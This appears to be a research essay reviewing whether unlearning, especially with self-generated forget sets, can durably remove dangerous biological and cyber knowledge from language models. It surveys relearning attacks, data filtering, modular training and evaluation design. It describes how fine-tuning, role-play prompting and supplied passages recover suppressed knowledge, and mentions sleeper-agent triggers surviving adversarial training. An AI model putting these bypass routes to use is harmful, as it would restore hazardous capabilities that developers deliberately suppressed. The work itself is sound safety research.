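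*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu et al., 2025) distinguishes methods that only interfere with how the prompt guides the image from methods that make the concept unlikely whatever the prompt. Its tests include giving the model part of a picture to complete, changing the path from noise to image, and using a separate classifier to steer the image towards the concept. If a model never draws a truck on request but fills in the missing half of one, it has lost the link from the word to the image but still has much of what it needs to draw trucks.

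## Is the approach good enough for dangerous capabilities?

Suppose a company builds a medical product on an open-weight language model and wants to remove what the model knows about making viruses more dangerous. The company has the weights but not the training corpus, and it does not want to collect texts on the subject. Source-free unlearning seems to suit this case. The developer of a new model might want it too, because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are public, as Anthropic pointed out in a July 2026 statement on open models.

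If a classifier made to forget trucks still recognizes one occasionally, its owner can usually tolerate the error. Even small remnants of knowledge about biological or cyber attacks matter more, and someone may work hard to recover the rest.

### Standard forget sets are already stand-ins

Most research on removing dangerous capabilities relies on WMDP, which has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Researchers apply unlearning directly to off-the-shelf models because the questions overlap with what models learn in pretraining, as *ICCU* (2026) notes. The biology questions come from selected PubMed papers and the security questions from GitHub passages, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026). The biology forget corpus has 24,453 documents, and downloading it requires registration.

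Like other forget sets for open-weight models, these documents may never have been in the training data of the models that have to forget them. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) state in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a forget set for removing a capability is a curated sample of that capability and need not be part of the training data. Surrogates written by a model are one step further removed from the original data. The expert corpus is at least real text on the right subject, so results with it are a reasonable upper estimate of what surrogates can achieve. If knowledge comes back quickly after unlearning on that corpus, there is little reason to expect better results from surrogates, which leave things out.

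### How quickly the knowledge returns

A relearning test on a language model can mislead because fine-tuning on the forgotten facts may teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made Llama 3 unlearn five groups of 157 facts, retrained it on four of the groups (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. If the model answered correctly on the fifth group, those facts had probably remained in the weights after unlearning.

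Their definition of removal is strict. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete when

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the unlearned weights would look no different if the true answer had been a different one. This only makes sense for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

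The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. When a method had done little harm to other abilities, the recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88%, which means the method had hidden most of that knowledge instead of removing it. This was true of every method tested, including RMU.

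Deeb and Roger also found that tests on facts inserted by fine-tuning may overestimate how robust unlearning is. The planted personal records and invented authors used to test self-generated forget sets are such facts, so those results may be somewhat too optimistic.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning is most viable for privacy, where the target is a set of identifiable records, and much less viable for controlling capabilities. One of their objections is that, however good the forget set is, a model that has forgotten a particular chemical synthesis may work out the same route, or a different one, from harmless chemistry it still knows. Removing the harmless chemistry as well would make the model much less useful to legitimate users.

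Newer evaluations measure how much text an attacker needs to give a model the missing capability. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters from scratch, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They left out the most medical fifth of the corpus. They also applied RMU to a filtered model after pretraining. In another version, they added suppression during pretraining, taking one step of gradient ascent on medical documents after every 50 ordinary steps. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed text until its loss on other PubMed text was as low as that of a model trained on the full corpus. The table gives the PubMed tokens needed, in millions.

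| Parameters | Filtering documents | Filtering single tokens | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

RMU always increased the amount of training an attacker needed by less than half, although it used as many medical tokens as the suppression method that worked far better. For the largest model, training on 150,000 tokens was enough to undo RMU, less than a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining data. These counts probably make recovery look faster than it is, because the loss on PubMed text also falls when a model learns how medical papers are written. Suppression's advantage is also less secure than the table suggests. By the end of a longer attack, which used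 roughly 16 million tokens for the largest model, suppression no longer had a lead over token filtering on medical exam questions.

### A more durable edit

The most encouraging result for unlearning after training comes from *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026). They first asked why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They ran text containing the biology knowledge to be removed through Llama 3.1 and split the activations into principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The top components carried content shared with harmless text, including common words such as "the", while the lower ones carried the specific facts.

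With existing unlearning methods, between 33% and 41% of the analysed part of the update fell in the top 50 components. When a simulated attacker fine-tuned the model, 34% of the update fell there. Unlearning and relearning therefore change largely the same directions, so unlearning harms general ability and is easy to undo.

RepSelect damps those directions before each update. In simplified form, it replaces an activation a with

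a′ = a − Σ_i (1 − λ_min/λ_i)·⟨a, v_i⟩·v_i,

where v_i is the i-th principal direction, λ_i is its singular value (larger for more prominent directions), λ_min is the smallest of these values, and the sum covers the top 512 directions. The most prominent directions almost vanish and the rest stay as they were. Only about 6% of the resulting update falls in the top 50 components.

Sondej and colleagues allowed every method the same small amount of disruption to ordinary text, then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for ten passes on separate texts about the same subject. After the attack, RepSelect still reduced the probability of correct answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best alternative did, across three models and five datasets. General knowledge stayed within 1–2% of the original.

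This is real progress, but the multiples look large partly because so little of the other methods' forgetting lasted. The biology attack also used only 282 short texts, while the hardest tests of filtered models have used hundreds of millions of tokens.

The diagnosis also suggests a weakness in surrogate forget sets. If durable forgetting depends on specific details, the forget set has to contain them, and self-generated forget sets tend to omit them. A general textbook chapter on viruses, for example, would mostly activate the shared directions that RepSelect avoids. This remains a guess because nobody seems to have tested RepSelect on surrogate text, but the experiment would take little effort.

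### Leaving the knowledge out of training

A developer who controls pretraining can remove dangerous documents before the model learns from them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for models with 6.9 billion parameters. A language model extracted key terms from the WMDP biology corpus, and the simplest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the total. A two-stage version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept the ones it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and did no visible harm to unrelated abilities.

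The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a substitute for a dangerous subject and filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering was ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. On medical text, their largest model did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

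In a second experiment, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a set of ordinary encyclopedia articles with no special connection to biological threats. This quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text, but the filtered models learned nothing dangerous from the articles. An attacker can therefore restore suppressed knowledge without any hazardous text, while a model that never learned the subject needs an outside source for it.

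Filtering may protect a model mainly by forcing an attacker to find suitable text, since the compute needed to reverse it costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker with a suitable dataset could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100. They also trained protein models, which learn from amino-acid sequences instead of words, on data without viral proteins. Fine-tuning the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, on the removed protein families restored the lost performance for $47 to $79. Viral sequences are easy to find in public databases, so filtering gives protein models little protection.

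Filtering also has a weakness that suppression can partly offset. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues answered questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, while models with Circuit Breaking did not. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, but no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

Some researchers confine dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the network instead of filtering it out of the training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) lets dangerous text update only certain weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea with GRAM, a method that gives each dangerous subject its own group of neurons. A developer can then delete a group from the public version of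 the model and keep it for vetted users. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deletion worked about as well as filtering and was similarly hard to reverse. When half of the training data lacked labels, GRAM isolated the knowledge better than filtering did. In the same experiments, knowledge removed by a post-training unlearning method again returned to nearly its original level.

All of these methods require the training corpus and a new pretraining run. The company in the example has neither.

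### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues propose a method that starts from a trained model. They first tested whether completely removing a capability from a model's outputs is enough to remove it from the model. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A model that started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs learned Korean only about as fast as the English-only model.

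This experiment puts an upper bound on how well in-place unlearning with surrogates can work. The update used real forget text and the outputs of a real reference model, which an owner without the original data lacks, yet the capability survived in the weights. Better surrogates alone would not have helped. An in-place method that trains only on outputs needs some other way to change the internal computation that produces them.

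Lee and colleagues therefore suppress the capability in the original model with an existing unlearning method, then train a student with new weights to copy the result. This closely resembles filtered distillation, except that the teacher no longer gives useful answers, so the inputs can be natural text that nobody has filtered or labelled. The student can still pick up any signal left in the teacher's probabilities. In arithmetic tests, a teacher that kept 6.8% accuracy on the operations it was meant to forget produced a less robust student than one that kept 1.3%.

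A complete restart is expensive, so they also tried damaging the original weights only in part:

θ_new = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N.

θ_suppressed are the weights after ordinary unlearning, N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0 (no damage) towards 1 (little of the original left). Distillation then repairs the general abilities. More damage gave more resistance to relearning but needed more repair. At the strongest setting, the model was about as hard to retrain as one that had never seen the forgotten data, for 60–80% of the compute of training from scratch. Only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels.

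Most companies could not come close to affording even 60% of a large model's pretraining run. Results with much less training have so far been less convincing. Lee and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, setting α to 0.25 and distilling on text amounting to 0.015% of the original corpus. The hazardous knowledge became harder to relearn, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88%. Other methods reached a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute their result to the short training.

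The method also assumes access to unlabelled pretraining text. An owner without it could substitute public web text or text generated by the model. Using generated text would make the procedure nearly source-free, but there is reason to doubt that it could cover everything a language model has learned. In data-free distillation, students fell further behind as the number of classes grew.

### What developers report

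Developers' 2026 accounts of their safeguards emphasize controls around the model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes an input filter that refuses almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. OpenAI treats its new models as having high capability in biology, chemistry and computer security, and relies on a set of safeguards to limit the risk (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Releasing such a model makes sense only if the developer keeps the weights private.

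The closest thing to a report of unlearning is Anthropic's April 2026 statement that, while training Claude Opus 4.7, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Anthropic did not name the method or measure its effect separately, and the model still came with filters that block high-risk requests. The company has also experimented with filtering weapons-related text out of pretraining data. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that no Claude model uses GRAM and that it is not certain one ever will. A developer may be using unlearning without publishing the details, but no public case shows how surrogate-based removal performs in a released model.

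### What surrogates make harder

Surrogates cover only what someone can get the model to produce, and safety training can make dangerous knowledge unusually hard to elicit. This may be why Llama 3's biosecurity set was poor. Sondej and colleagues found a related problem even with real forget text: if an input does not activate the model's dangerous knowledge, the update may change harmless features instead. They therefore train a temporary adapter on the forget set to bring the behaviour out, compute the update with the adapter in place, and then discard the adapter. The results were less durable without this step. An owner without a forget set could train the adapter only on surrogates, which are limited by the same difficulty in eliciting the knowledge.

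The better the synthesized inputs substitute for the original data, the more dangerous they are. Role-play prompts and repeated probing can make a model produce information it would normally withhold, and filtering the output for relevance concentrates the dangerous material. The resulting forget set needs the same protection as the corpus it replaces. Random vectors and optimized gibberish would be safer to keep, but there is much weaker evidence that unlearning on them generalizes to natural text.

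Synthetic text can also have the opposite of its intended effect. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the WMDP biology corpus with false information and mixed the result into the later part of training, hoping that wrong beliefs would block the right ones. This often raised the filtered models' test scores instead. They suspect that the biology-like text taught the models to exploit shortcuts in the test. Unlearning trains a model away from the synthetic text, so it may not have the same effect. Still, the experiment shows that synthetic documents on a subject can change test scores for reasons unrelated to whether their facts are true.

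Verifying the removal is the hardest problem. An owner without the original data might generate test questions with the same model that wrote the forget set. Those questions would have the same gaps as the forget set, so facts the model left out would be neither unlearned nor tested.

### The case for using it anyway

The strongest argument for surrogates is that an attacker could also use a good forget corpus to restore the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used the WMDP forget corpus this way when they fine-tuned their filtered models. Each extra copy sent to a company that wants to make its model safer could leak. Surrogates can stay on one machine, and the owner can delete them after the update.

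Unlearning is also feasible for people who could never retrain a model. A RepSelect run takes 5 to 20 minutes once the forget text exists, and a self-generated forget set may require only the name of a subject.

If the original weights are public, a third-party company that edits the model protects only its own product, because anyone who wants the dangerous knowledge can download the original. The product's users can send prompts but can't access the weights. Prompting is a much weaker threat than fine-tuning, so suppressing the knowledge may be enough. With real rather than synthesized forget text, RepSelect was almost unaffected by prompts that contained worked examples of the forbidden material. The company can also add input and output filters, and the unlearned model would limit the damage when a prompt gets past them. It should repeat its tests after any later fine-tuning, since fine-tuning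 on even harmless text can undo suppression.

A developer about to publish weights needs forgetting that survives fine-tuning. It usually also has the training corpus, so it can use filtering or modular training for the next model. For a model that already exists, surrogate-based unlearning could be a first step before distillation. It could also supplement filtering, much as Circuit Breaking did by preventing the model from using dangerous passages in the prompt, though researchers have shown this only with real forget text. On present evidence, surrogate-based unlearning is a reasonable extra layer for a hosted product, but it does not justify releasing the weights of a model that would be too dangerous to release without it.

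### Tests before claiming removal

A developer who wants to claim more than that should start with real test items, written by people who had no part in making the surrogates. An outside institute could keep the items and return only the scores, so that the developer doesn't need to hold them. The items should test facts that are independent of one another, as in Deeb and Roger's design, so that testers can retrain the model on some and test it on the rest.

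Existing questions need care. On the WMDP biology test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of 1,273. They also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. Some questions are not dangerous at all. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a check of 128 security questions, 20 of which tested harmless knowledge, such as the command for changing a file's permissions. A model with 58% accuracy that forgot only the dangerous material should therefore end at about

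(0.25 · 108 + 0.58 · 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30,

and not at the 25% that guessing would give. A score of 25% would suggest that the method had removed harmless knowledge as well.

The next requirement is a relearning curve, compared with the curve of a model that never learned the material. A developer usually cannot produce such a reference for its own model, but the method can first be tested on other models. O'Brien and colleagues published a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data, along with versions trained on filtered data. Someone could make the unfiltered model forget using surrogates alone and see whether it relearns as slowly as the filtered ones. The attack should train on harmless text as well as text on the subject, because a capability that returns after training on harmless text was clearly suppressed rather than removed. It should also use whichever learning rate and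 schedule work best for the attacker, as Glarou and Jaggi did, and continue well past the first few hundred steps. The class-relearning audit showed with classifiers how much a weaker attack can miss.

Finally, testers should try to elicit the knowledge with methods unlike those that produced the synthesized forget set. If that set came from role-play prompts, testing with more of them will probably reveal little, just as adversarial training on discovered prompts left sleeper agents' real triggers working. Fine-tuning, worked examples in the prompt, other languages and direct changes to the model's activations are better choices. The developer should also publish the result of combining fine-tuning with a passage that contains the answer, even though no model has yet passed that test.
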